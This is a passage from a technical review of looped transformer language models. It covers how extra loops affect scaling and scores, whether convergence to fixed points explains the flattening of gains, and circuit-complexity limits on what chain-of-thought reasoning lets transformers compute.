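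Here r is the number of loops, N_rec is the number of parameters inside the loop, N_once is the number outside it and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much extra loops help. At φ = 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks, and at φ = 0 the repeats would add nothing.

The fitted value was 0.46. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, a block that runs four times is equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks but uses as much compute as four. In one example, a 410-million-parameter model with four loops matched a 580-million-parameter model without loops, which saved memory but took as much training compute as a one-billion-parameter model.

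Validation loss reflects both recall of facts and reasoning, though, and loops seem to help reasoning more. Saunshi and colleagues compared a 24-layer language model of about one billion parameters with models of k layers looped 24/k times, so that all of them applied 24 layers. The looped models did much better on "reasoning primitives", which are simple tests of reasoning, for every k they tried, even though they had parameters for only k layers. When Ouro's developers trained small models to memorise invented biographies, however, looping did not increase the amount stored, which was about two bits per parameter with or without loops.

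Ouro's benchmark results fit this pattern. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 82.4% on MATH500, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3-4B, a non-looped model almost three times its size. On MMLU, however, it scored 67.4%, below Qwen3-4B's 73.2%. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for looping at scale. Its largest model, Loopie, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token. It runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. Loopie at first trailed an ordinary model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, but overtook it after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Smaller looped models also beat their ordinary counterparts at all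 four sizes tested.

Gao and colleagues call this comparison compute-matched, but they matched training time rather than the number of operations. Loopie does about 1.42 times as much nominal computation per token. It still trains in the same time because it stores fewer layers, which frees memory for larger batches that use the hardware more efficiently. Their result doesn't contradict that of Schwethelm and colleagues, because looping can give better results for the same hardware time even if it gives worse results for the same number of operations.

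They stopped at two loops because returns from further loops fell quickly compared with those from adding the same number of new layers. Extra loops also use more memory when the model generates text. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that a standard key-value cache stores separate entries for every loop.

Gao and colleagues also propose comparing looped models with ordinary ones by multiplying parameters by loops, which would match Huginn with a 112-billion-parameter model. That comparison is too harsh, because only about 1.5 billion of Huginn's parameters are in the loop. Geiping and colleagues estimate that Huginn uses about as much compute at test time as a 50-billion-parameter model. Even so, it scored roughly as well as the first OLMo model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about three times as much text.

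*Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) found that the benefit of extra loops in its mixture-of-experts models depended on whether computation was held fixed. When the models used fewer experts per token to offset the computation of additional loops, performance improved up to four loops and then stayed flat at five and six. When computation could grow with the number of loops, the average score over seven tasks was highest at 12 loops.

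With a fixed amount of compute, more loops also mean less training text. At equal parameters and compute, Prairie and colleagues' best looped models had a lower loss than single-pass models trained on more text. Their results on Core, an average over many benchmarks, were less clear. The looped models scored higher at four compute budgets, lower at four and the same at one, though they scored higher at the largest budget for both model sizes.

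### Gains that an average hides

Most tokens are easy to predict. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model's first pass got only about 7% of tokens wrong. If only those tokens benefit from more loops, the average loss will barely change. Going from five training loops to seven lowered DeepLoop's loss at the medium size by 0.008 per loop. If all of that came from 7% of the tokens, their loss would fall by about 0.12 per loop, and the probability of the right token would rise by about 12%. Nobody has shown that DeepLoop's gains are concentrated in this way, but the average doesn't rule it out.

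*Think-at-Hard* also tested giving a second pass only to hard tokens. An oracle that knew the right answers skipped the extra pass on 81–88% of tokens, and accuracy rose by 2.1%. Much of the benefit came from leaving correct predictions alone, since a second pass sometimes made them wrong. A real system has no such oracle, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to an achievable gain. Ouro uses a learned gate to decide when to stop looping. With an average of 2.5 loops, it scored about 66% on MMLU, compared with 67.4% for four loops on every token.

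The number of loops that help on the same questions can also depend on how many worked examples the prompt includes. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after eight to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question. With one example it improved until about loop 20, and with 25 to 50 examples until about loop 32. A test using only the bare questions would have put the limit at around a third of that. The questions that take more loops aren't always the ones a person would expect to be harder. When Huginn could stop as soon as its predictions settled, it used 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

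These hidden gains lie within the range of loops used in training. *SanSi* includes tasks whose difficulty depends on the number of steps, such as following a chain of claims about who is lying or tracking objects as people swap them. If an average were hiding a need for more loops, it should show up on these tasks. But on chains longer than those used in training, 16 loops did almost the same as eight: 72.7% against 72.6% on the liar chains and 64.0% against 63.7% on the swaps.

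### What the curves share and where they differ

Early loops bring most of the gain in nearly every stable model, whether they are added during training or at test time. Once a language model is trained, its performance peaks or levels off near the number of loops used in training. Extra loops tend to help more on tasks that involve several steps of reasoning than on tasks that depend on stored facts.

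Results differ on what happens when a model runs more loops than it was trained with. Parcae's loss stays flat, while Ouro's and *SanSi*'s accuracy falls. With more loops at test time, loss approaches a floor exponentially, but the gains from training with more loops fade more slowly. In Schwethelm and colleagues' formula, the value of a looped block grows as r^0.46, where r is the number of loops, and the formula sets no upper limit on that value. The useful number of loops ranges from two in Loopie to about 32 in Huginn, and it depends on the task, the training method and whether the comparison accounts for compute. None of these results covers a large model with many loops, since Loopie has 20 billion parameters but stops at two loops, and Huginn runs 32 or more but has only 3.5 billion parameters.

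## Whether convergence explains the flattening of gains

The mathematics of fixed points predicts shrinking changes, and the score curves of looped models show shrinking gains. To conclude that the first explains the second takes four premises:

1. Trained loops approach fixed points.
2. Once the state stops moving, the output stops changing too.
3. Scores flatten at about the loop where the state stops moving.
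4. No other explanation fits the curves as well.

The first premise is true of some looped language models but not of Ouro. The second is nearly true by definition. The last two are harder to defend, because some models' scores flatten while their states are still changing, and in language models the number of training loops predicts the plateau at least as well as convergence does.

### Which loops settle

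*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* followed the hidden states of four models on 256 GSM8K questions. The models were Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, a Parcae model with 770 million parameters, and a one-billion-parameter Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. The researchers treated the state after loop 128 as the fixed point and measured each earlier state's distance from it. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama got close very quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. The distance is zero at loop 128 by construction, so the evidence for convergence is how early the distance drops.

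A looped block of layers still computes after its state converges. Suppose the block maps a state X to itself. Applying the first layer to both sides of that equation shows that the state after the first layer is also a fixed point, but of the same layers started one place later. The same argument applies to each later layer, so there is a fixed point after each layer. In Parcae, each pass through these points resembles one full pass through a comparable model without loops.

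Exceptions are rare. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens on GSM8K oscillated or kept sliding in one direction. A long prompt describing a persona raised this to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the questions then contained at least one such token. The researchers chose their thresholds by inspecting the trajectories, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the behaviour stayed rare when they varied the thresholds.

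Architecture has a large effect on whether a loop settles. In randomly initialised 12-layer models, no design settled without input injection. Most designs settled with it, but Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers did not. In a design that leaves the running state unnormalised, the state's length grew without limit, so each loop's contribution became negligible by comparison and the state's direction stopped changing. A test based on direction alone would have wrongly counted this as convergence.

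Huang and colleagues trained models that always ran five loops, but varied how many of those loops they used to adjust the weights. Running the finished model for 64 loops raised perplexity by more than 25% when they had used all five, but by at most 2% when they had used only the last two. The design and the number of training loops were the same, so this is causal evidence that the training signal can also push a loop towards a fixed point or away from one.

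### What a settled state does to the output

The layers after the loop compute a continuous function of the state, so a state that stops moving gives a prediction that stops changing. Attention inside the loop settles as well. *A Mechanistic Analysis* proves a bound that, with the best known constant for softmax, becomes

change in attention pattern ≤ (Bκ / √d) · change in the layer's input

Here B is an upper limit on the size of the layer's input, κ is the size of the product of the query and key weight matrices, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. In all four models, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops.

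Flattening gains do not imply that a model's state has converged. Ouro's state never settles, but its attention patterns repeat closely over the first eight loops and its predictions come close to settling. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far the prediction after each loop diverged from the final one. For Ouro 1.4B, the divergence fell from 0.71 bits after the first loop to 0.013 bits after the third, so the fourth and last loop changes the prediction very little. Ouro's scores therefore flatten within its training range even though its state has no fixed point to reach.

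Tokens in the same text also settle at different times. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between a token's position and the loop at which it settled in Huginn, and some tokens settled before others that came earlier in the text. A token may therefore spend several loops reading from earlier tokens that are still changing.

One experiment tested how much the path to the endpoint matters by changing what a new token could read. Normally, each of the token's loops reads the keys and values that earlier tokens produced in the same loop. In the experiment, every loop read those from the earlier tokens' last loop. If the earlier tokens settle quickly, this swap should make little difference. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model always trained with five loops, the swap cut the GSM8K score from 50.6% to 21.2%. A model trained with varying numbers of loops scored 47.9% with the swap,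 and its average on seven other benchmarks stayed within 0.4 points of its normal result.

Because this is an intervention, it shows that the fixed-depth model depended on intermediate states. But without the intervention, that model also had the higher of the two scores, 50.6%, so a loop can be useful without being near a fixed point.

### The loop as an unfinished calculation

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) applies Banach's bound to a loop that starts from the token embeddings. On this view, a model with a finite number of loops is running a fixed-point calculation that stops early. The result applies to any looped model that meets three assumptions: the loop maps some ball of states into itself, it is a contraction inside that ball, and the embeddings lie in the ball.

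Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad acknowledge that a trained transformer may not meet these conditions. They state the result for models of Ouro's type, and Ouro was the only one of the four models that kept drifting. They also point out that training with a fixed number of loops can produce a model like Buehlmaier's, which loses its answer after the last training loop. In such a model, the early loops do not produce an approximation that later loops would improve.

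Their own design, the Attractor Model, is meant to meet the conditions. An ordinary stack of layers produces an initial output, and a small looped module refines it until it stops changing. Training computes the gradient at this fixed point. At 770 million parameters, with the same training data, the Attractor Model reached a validation perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer.

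Parcae improved up to about eight loops at test time. The Attractor Model performed best after one loop, and at the largest size it did about as well with none, because training had moved the initial proposal almost onto the fixed point. The convergence account predicts this, since looping doesn't change a state that is already at the fixed point. However, at this size the Attractor Model has 35 ordinary layers and two looped ones, while Parcae has 18 layers in all. The extra ordinary layers may do much of the computation that Parcae does in its loop.

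The comparison also can't show why Parcae stopped improving at eight loops, because the model was trained with an average of eight. In the same paper, a projection of one Parcae state over 16 loops shows it still drifting in the later loops, after the scores had levelled off. *A Mechanistic Analysis* found faster convergence in Parcae, so the two ways of measuring movement don't fully agree.

### Whether scores flatten when the state stops

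The best evidence that they do comes from puzzles. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) introduces FPRM, a seven-million-parameter solver that stops looping when its state stops changing. On a task that involved combining a sequence of permutations of five items, FPRM trained on sequences of 32 and scored 98.1% on sequences of 128.

The main baseline was TRM, Jolicoeur-Martineau's 2025 looped puzzle solver of the same size. TRM scored 45.8% on the longer sequences. With an added convolution layer that suits the task, it reached 91.4%, but this fell to 65.3% when it used its learned stopping rule. FPRM was right almost every time when it stopped at convergence, so little improvement can have remained on this task after the state settled.

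The same paper also has evidence against the premise. Movahedi and colleagues trained two versions of FPRM on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, with the normalisation layers placed differently in each. The median change per loop was similar in both versions and stayed below the stopping threshold, yet one version kept improving for almost twice as much computation as the other. If gains ended when the state settled, both versions should have stopped improving at about the same point.

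The median may be the wrong measure here. Further gains can come only from unsolved puzzles, and a minority of states could still be moving after the median state has stopped. A fair test would compare movement and accuracy for each puzzle.

### Later loops that undo correct work

A score can also flatten because new successes and new failures cancel out. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, found such failures in TRM, whose accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1% after 1,872.

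TRM's state did not settle in that time. Within five updates of TRM first solving a puzzle, the state was changing by only 3% of its size per update, but the change then rose back to 10% and stayed there. After 36 updates, TRM had lost 19.7% of its solutions. In a separate test, the researchers disturbed the state by one part in 10,000. Within 12 updates, the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states had grown to about the size of the state itself, which means the loop magnifies small errors and is not contracting.

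TRM replaces its old state with each new output. Li and colleagues' alternative, InfiLoop, moves only part of the way towards the new output z:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) · ( z(t) − h(t−1) )

InfiLoop computes the step size γ, which lies between 0 and 1, by weighing the new output's learned score against the scores of earlier outputs, which fade over time. On average γ was about 0.40 while the model was searching and 0.91 on the update that completed the grid. It then returned to 0.56, the value it would have if all outputs scored equally. After the model solved a puzzle, the state changed by 0.3% per update. Every solved puzzle was still solved 36 updates later, even when the researchers disturbed the state by up to 30%.

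The link between γ and correctness is only a correlation. Removing the learned score, however, lowered accuracy by six to seven points, whether the researchers did it during training or only at test time. So the score helps, but this doesn't prove that overwriting the state caused TRM's decline, because InfiLoop's update rule also changes what the model learns. Overwriting doesn't always lower accuracy, either. One TRM, which the team trained with its published recipe, rose from 73.6% in the standard test to 83.65% after 24,960 layers.

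InfiLoop's headline score on Sudoku-Extreme is 97.9%, compared with 94.2% for FPRM. These are results for complete systems, each with its own test procedure. A controlled comparison, which ran the models for the same numbers of layers, is more informative about flattening:

| Layers run | InfiLoop accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5 |
| 1,872 | 90.9 |
| 3,744 | 92.4 |
| 24,960 | 92.74 |

As Li and colleagues report, accuracy kept rising beyond 20,000 layers, but the last 21,000 layers added only a third of a percentage point. FPRM gained more over the same range, rising from 90.1% to 91.63%. Protecting correct work raised accuracy and removed the decline, but the gains still flattened.

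One of InfiLoop's ablations suggests that settling can itself limit accuracy. If the scores of earlier outputs never fade, their total keeps growing and each new output tends to move the state less than the one before, so the state has to settle even if it hasn't found the solution. The version without fading solved 38.4% of puzzles, and only 40.2% with about ten times as much computation. A version with a fixed rate of fading went from 74.0% to 77.9%. The two versions were trained separately, so poorer learning may account for part of the gap.

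### The number of loops in training

For language models, the simplest rival explanation is that training never rewarded running more loops. Parcae levels off near the average number of loops used in training. Huang and colleagues' models trained at a fixed depth of five loops did best at five and got sharply worse with fewer or more. When the training signal covered only the last two loops, the model stayed nearly level out to 64 loops but didn't improve. Neither kind of model gained from running past its training depth, although only the second settled.

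*A Mechanistic Analysis* reports the cleanest experiment on this point. It replaces the matrix that carries the old state into the next loop of a 140-million-parameter Parcae with a single number, ρ, which is the spectral radius of the linear part of the update, excluding the attention and feed-forward layers. The experiment trained versions with ρ from 0.25 to 1, using eight loops on average and never more than 16. At ρ = 1 the hidden vectors kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran for more loops than in training. In the stable versions perplexity stayed level.

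Because only ρ differed, the comparison is causal evidence that stability keeps a curve from turning down after the training range. It doesn't show whether settling ends the gains within that range, because it compared stable loops with unstable ones. Testing that would require comparing loops that settle quickly with loops that settle slowly.

### Tokens that need no more loops

An average curve can also flatten because only the hard tokens still gain. Huang and colleagues give an example from their 1.6-billion-parameter model. They varied the number of loops the model used to read the prompt, but always gave it five loops per token to write the answer.

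| Loops on the prompt | Validation perplexity | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.31 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 3.11 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 44.3 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 47.9 |

Going from two loops to five lowered perplexity by just over 1% but raised the share of mathematics problems solved by almost half. The flattening of the loss is therefore a poor indicator of when loops stop being useful for a particular task. The mathematics score also flattens, but after more loops than the loss does.

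Liu and colleagues' measurements also fit convergence. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn's prediction after its first loop differed from its final answer on 51% of questions. After loop 16, with 16 loops remaining, it differed on only 7%. The same pattern would also appear if the model had solved the easy questions and made no progress on the rest.

### Settling in the wrong place

A loop may also converge and be wrong, as with the false attractors in Sudoku. Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model's last state is the best it can offer. Their method, LoopCD, compares the scores that the model gives to each possible next token after the first loop, z₁, with those after the last loop, z_R. It then pushes further in the same direction:

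z′ = z_R + ω · (z_R − z₁)

The constant ω sets the strength of the push. The method needs no training or extra loops. The baseline is the same model with the same prompts but without the push. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the method raised the accuracy of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking from 61.88% to 73.33%, or about three and a half more problems per attempt. A version that extrapolates the hidden state raised Huginn's score on the coding test HumanEval from 22.56% to 31.71%.

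LoopCD's push almost certainly carries Huginn's state past its fixed point, to a state where the model writes better code, rather than only completing the loop's convergence. If the state approaches its fixed point in a straight line, the push lands exactly on that point when the distance remaining at the last loop is ω/(1 + ω) of the distance at the reference loop. The HumanEval run used ω = 0.3 and loop 7 as its reference, so 23% of the distance at loop 7 would have to remain at loop 32, but Huginn settles much faster than that.

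LoopCD's results elsewhere are less consistent. It improved GSM8K scores in six of ten comparisons and lowered them in the other four. It also lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 64.79% to 61.88% on a Qwen model that Chen and colleagues' method had converted into a looped model without further training. The largest gains come when the model is undecided. On ARC-Challenge, scores across four models rose by 6.4 to 13.3 points on the fifth of questions where the model was least confident, and by at most 0.4 points on the fifth where it was most confident.

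LoopCD could also replace some of the loops. Halving the number of loops lowered the models' average scores on seven multiple-choice tests by 0.17 to 1.29 points, and LoopCD made up the loss in all six settings that Liu and colleagues tried. The later loops apparently add only a small improvement on these tests, one that is easy to predict from the earlier loops.

The possibility that the state settles at a wrong fixed point complements the convergence account, because it requires the state to converge. Convergence would then explain why further loops stop helping, and the position of the fixed point would explain why the score levels off where it does.

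### From puzzles to language

Much of the evidence about extra loops comes from Sudoku and may not transfer to language models. InfiLoop was trained at a depth of about 500 layers, and its accuracy was still rising at more than seven times that depth. The language models that converge level off near their training depth. Training depth therefore seems to limit gains in language but not in Sudoku. This may be because a puzzle solver can keep searching by repeatedly revising a complete answer, while a language model has one token to predict. Movahedi and colleagues note that they tested only algorithmic tasks, and Li and colleagues tested InfiLoop only on puzzles.

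Language models probably overwrite correct answers too. When *SanSi* ran past its training depth, it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and Ouro's scores also fall. Ouro's state doesn't settle, like TRM's, while Huginn's state settles and its score holds steady. But Ouro and Huginn also differ in training data, layout and number of training loops, so whether the state settles may not explain the difference in their scores.

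Puzzle scores can also be hard to reproduce. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad reported 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme for an Attractor Model with 27 million parameters, but Movahedi and colleagues got 71.4% when they tried to replicate the result.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to damp the updates of a trained language model. Damping doesn't move the fixed points and changes only how fast the model approaches them. With half-size steps, an error that used to halve on each loop shrinks by a quarter, so it takes 2.4 times as many loops to reach the same size. An error that used to shrink by a tenth takes 2.05 times as many. If convergence causes the plateau, the damped model should need at least twice as many loops to reach it, and the score there should be the same. If training has instead tuned the model to produce its answer at a certain loop, damping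 should lower the score at that loop, and further loops may not restore it.

Movahedi and colleagues varied the damping in FPRM to trade accuracy against computation, but nobody seems to have varied it in a language model to find out why the gains flatten.

Damping would also delay the point at which easy tokens finish, so it can't settle the matter alone. Each rival needs its own intervention:

| Explanation | Intervention | Result that would support it |
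|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Halve every step in a finished model | The plateau comes at least twice as late, at the same height |
| Training range | Double the training loops and keep ρ the same | The plateau moves out to the new range |
| Easy tokens | Score only the tokens that the first loop gets wrong | Their curve keeps rising after the average has flattened |
| Overwriting | Keep each answer once it is right | The curve keeps rising where it used to flatten |
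| Wrong fixed point | Restart settled states from different noise | Some wrong answers become right |

Huginn and Parcae are good candidates because both converge and anyone can download them. Ouro could serve as a control for the damping test because it has no fixed point, so damping could not delay its convergence to one.

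## What writing out steps lets a transformer compute

Whether a loop converges depends on its trained weights, but other limits hold for every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove them. Theorists look for such limits in models that write out their reasoning by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, an older and better understood model of computation.

### Circuits and their classes

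A Boolean circuit passes n input bits through gates, each of which computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT. Its size is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the work takes if every gate fires as soon as its inputs are ready.

Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. In every class below except P, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with n, for example as n² or n³.

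| Class | Depth | Gates | Example problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC^0 | Constant | NOT, plus AND and OR with any number of inputs | Add two n-bit numbers |
| TC^0 | Constant | The same, plus majority | Decide whether n bits contain an odd number of 1s (parity) |
| NC^1 | About log n | NOT, plus AND and OR with two inputs | Track five objects through n rearrangements |
| TC^k | About (log n)^k | As in TC^0 | For k = 1, decide whether a path links two nodes of a directed graph |
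| P | No limit | Any algorithm that runs in polynomial time | Work out the output of a given circuit |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The path problem needs only about log n rounds because each round can join known paths end to end, doubling the path length the circuit has checked.

AC^0 lies inside TC^0, TC^0 inside NC^1, and NC^1 inside TC^1. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC^0 circuits cannot compute parity, which TC^0 circuits can, so AC^0 is strictly smaller than TC^0. Nobody has proved that TC^0 is strictly smaller than NC^1, though most theorists expect it is.

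A circuit family may contain unrelated circuits for different input lengths. Such "non-uniform" families can solve some undecidable problems, because the nth circuit can have the right answer for length n built in. In a uniform family, a single program with very little memory must be able to print all the circuits, which rules this out. Uniform results are closer to practice, since a language model uses the same weights for prompts of every length.

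### Why a single pass stays inside TC^0

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that uniform TC^0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means the hidden vector at each position holds at most c · log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. For a text of 1,024 tokens, this limit is 10c bits, which for small c is enough to point to any position but not to store the whole text.

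The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. A function of c · log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can compute it as a lookup table. The circuit uses one AND gate to recognise each input and one OR gate for each output bit, so its depth is 3, counting the NOT gates. Lookup tables can compute the embeddings, the score between any two positions and the entire feed-forward network, however complicated it is.

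Attention also has to add up n numbers. Threshold gates, which generalise majority gates, can do this in some constant depth s. A layer then needs depth 3 for the scores, s for their total, 3 for the weighted values, s for the sum of those values and 3 for the feed-forward network. With d layers and an initial lookup for the embeddings, the total is

depth = 3 + (9 + 2s) · d

A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues' serial depth does grow with text length, because it allows no threshold gates.)

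Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that this limit is tight when the width can grow polynomially with the input length n and the weights can differ for each n. Under those conditions, log-precision transformers can compute exactly the functions in non-uniform TC^0. They used fixed-point numbers and left open whether the limit still holds for floating-point models that round after every addition.

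With a fixed number of bits of precision, the limit drops to AC^0. A running total can then take only a fixed number of values, and rounding never reverses the order of two totals. The total can therefore get stuck at a value, but it can't keep alternating between odd and even, which computing parity requires.

### Tracking five objects

TC^0 circuits can track three or four objects, so they can solve the three-cup problem that opened this comparison. Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects is complete for NC^1, which means that very simple circuits can translate every other NC^1 problem into it. If TC^0 is smaller than NC^1, a fixed-depth transformer therefore can't track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences in a single pass.

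The task is easy with CoT. Each move in the table is a list of the objects' old places. For example, 31524 moves the object in third place to first, the object in first place to second, and so on.

| Move | Code | Order the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | ABCDE |
| P | 23451 | BCDEA |
| Q | 31524 | DBACE |
| Undo P | 51234 | EDBAC |
| Undo Q | 24153 | DAECB |

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can do this for any process with a fixed number of states. Here there are 120 states, one for each order of the objects, and each can have its own token. At each step, the last token gives the current order. The model counts the tokens it has written to find which move comes next, and attention retrieves that move. The feed-forward network then looks up the resulting order among the 120 × 120 combinations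 of order and move. A sequence of n moves takes n written orders plus one token for the answer.

The same four moves also act as an AND gate, which shows why five objects are hard to track without CoT. Suppose P and "undo P" happen only if one bit is 1, and Q and "undo Q" happen only if another bit is 1. If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel and the order returns to ABCDE. If both are 1, the order ends at DAECB.

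That result is a move that cycles through all five places, as P and Q do, so after relabelling the places it can serve as an input to another gate. Adding one more move turns the result into its opposite, which gives NOT. Each level of gates quadruples the length of the sequence, so a circuit of depth c · log₂ n becomes a polynomial-length sequence of n^(2c) moves. With three or four objects, nested sequences like this always cancel after a few levels.

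Li and colleagues trained transformers with few layers on this task. Without CoT, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five values, while models with CoT solved it. In a control, the model learned to predict all the intermediate orders but never read them back, and it still failed. The benefit of CoT therefore came from feeding the intermediate orders back in, not just from the extra training labels.

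Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, found the same contrast for school mathematics. If TC^0 is smaller than NC^1, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can, in one pass, evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length or solve systems of linear equations of every size, even when all numbers are taken modulo a prime. With CoT, five layers of fixed width are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. The steps look like ordinary written working.

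### Simulating a circuit gate by gate

Li and colleagues gave a general method for turning a circuit into a chain of thought. The embedding of each position stores the next gate's type and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward network computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a token.

Take the circuit "x₂ AND (NOT x₁)" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The inputs occupy positions 1 and 2.

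| Current position | Stored instruction | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | NOT of position 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | AND of positions 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

A transformer can evaluate a circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, however deep the circuit is, because each written token passes through all the layers again. The transformer's numbers need only a fixed number of bits, and its width only has to grow with log n, where n is the input length, so that every position has a distinct embedding. But the position embeddings store the circuit, so this construction needs a different transformer for each input length.

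### Simulating a Turing machine move by move

Merrill and Sabharwal avoided this by simulating a Turing machine, which has a finite set of states and a head that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Their transformer writes one token per move, and the token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. It never writes out the whole tape. To make the next move, the transformer:

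1. reads the current state from the last token;
2. adds up all the head's moves to find the cell it is on;
3. finds the latest token that recorded a write to that cell, and takes the symbol from it;
4. looks up the machine's rule for this state and symbol, and writes the next token.

Suppose the head writes A in cell 0, moves right, writes B in cell 1 and moves left. The moves add up to zero, so the head is back on cell 0, where it last wrote A. A cell the head has never written to still holds its original symbol.

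Step 3 is the hard part because attention computes averages. At position i, it gives the head's location h as h/i, but at position j it gives the same location as h/j. Layer normalisation solves this by rescaling each vector to a standard length. The vector (h/i, 1/i) points in the same direction as (h, 1) for every i, so after rescaling, the same cell gives the same vector at every position, and different cells give different vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the layer-norm hash.

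### How the number of steps changes what CoT can solve

If a transformer writes t tokens before its answer, Merrill and Sabharwal's results place it between two classes:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t moves, and SPACE(t + log n) contains those it can solve with about t + log n cells of memory. The upper limit on space holds because a machine can store the written tokens and recompute everything else. There is also an upper limit on time of roughly n² + t², because each new token attends to all earlier ones.

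| Written steps | What CoT can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside TC^0 |
| About (log n)^k | Nothing outside TC^(k−1) |
| About n | Everything a Turing machine solves in about n moves, including tracking any process with a fixed number of states |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P |

Logarithmic CoT adds little because so few CoTs of that length are possible. If each token is a 0 or a 1, log₂ n steps allow only n CoTs. A circuit can check all n in parallel, find the one the model would write and output its answer. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown only that such models can be simulated with logarithmic memory. Li and colleagues used this enumeration argument to lower the limit to non-uniform TC^0. Xu and Sato extended the argument to (log n)^k steps by dividing the steps into blocks of log n and simulating each block in constant depth.

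Linear CoT is much stronger, but it probably still can't parse every context-free language, a class that includes nested brackets and the syntax of most programming languages. If it could, those languages would be parsable in roughly n² time. The best known method takes about n^ω, where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.25, which narrows the gap. OpenAI's later proof that ω is exactly 9/4 doesn't settle whether n² parsing is possible, because parsing needs only true-or-false matrices and could use shortcuts that ordinary arithmetic doesn't allow.

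The CoT theorems make different assumptions:

| Source | Precision | Attention | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Grows with the logarithm of the text length, including written tokens | "Saturated" in the simulations: equal weight on the top-scoring positions and none elsewhere | Same for every input length |
| Feng and colleagues | Grows with log n | Ordinary softmax | Fixed number, but values may change with n |
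| Li and colleagues, gate simulation | Fixed number of bits | Softmax, with rounding after each operation | Different for each n |

Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine simulation also needs two small changes to the standard transformer. A position can't attend to itself, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input instead of the whole vector. The upper limits they prove hold with or without these changes.

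### How many steps a problem needs

These constructions show that a certain number of steps is enough. Proving that fewer steps would fail is harder, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few such lower bounds exist. The strongest come from Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, and don't depend on unproved conjectures. They assume unique hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score.

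| Problem | Steps needed, at least | Best known CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | About N | About N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | About N | About N log N |
| Median of N numbers | About N | About N |
| Path in a graph with E edges and V nodes | About E log V | About E log V |

The proof for parity fixes some of the input bits so that they "distract" the attention heads. After that, each hidden vector depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing those few bits for every written token then determines the whole CoT and the answer. If the CoT is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free, but changing them can't change the answer. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any one bit flips the answer.

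Amiri and colleagues also proved that no polynomial number of filler dots can replace the written steps for parity. In their experiments on inputs of up to 500 bits, models succeeded if the CoT kept roughly every third running parity, but not if it kept far fewer.

Hard attention is a severe restriction, though. Parity is in TC^0, and some transformers with softer attention can represent it without CoT. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether such models could learn to solve any of these problems with a CoT much shorter than the input.

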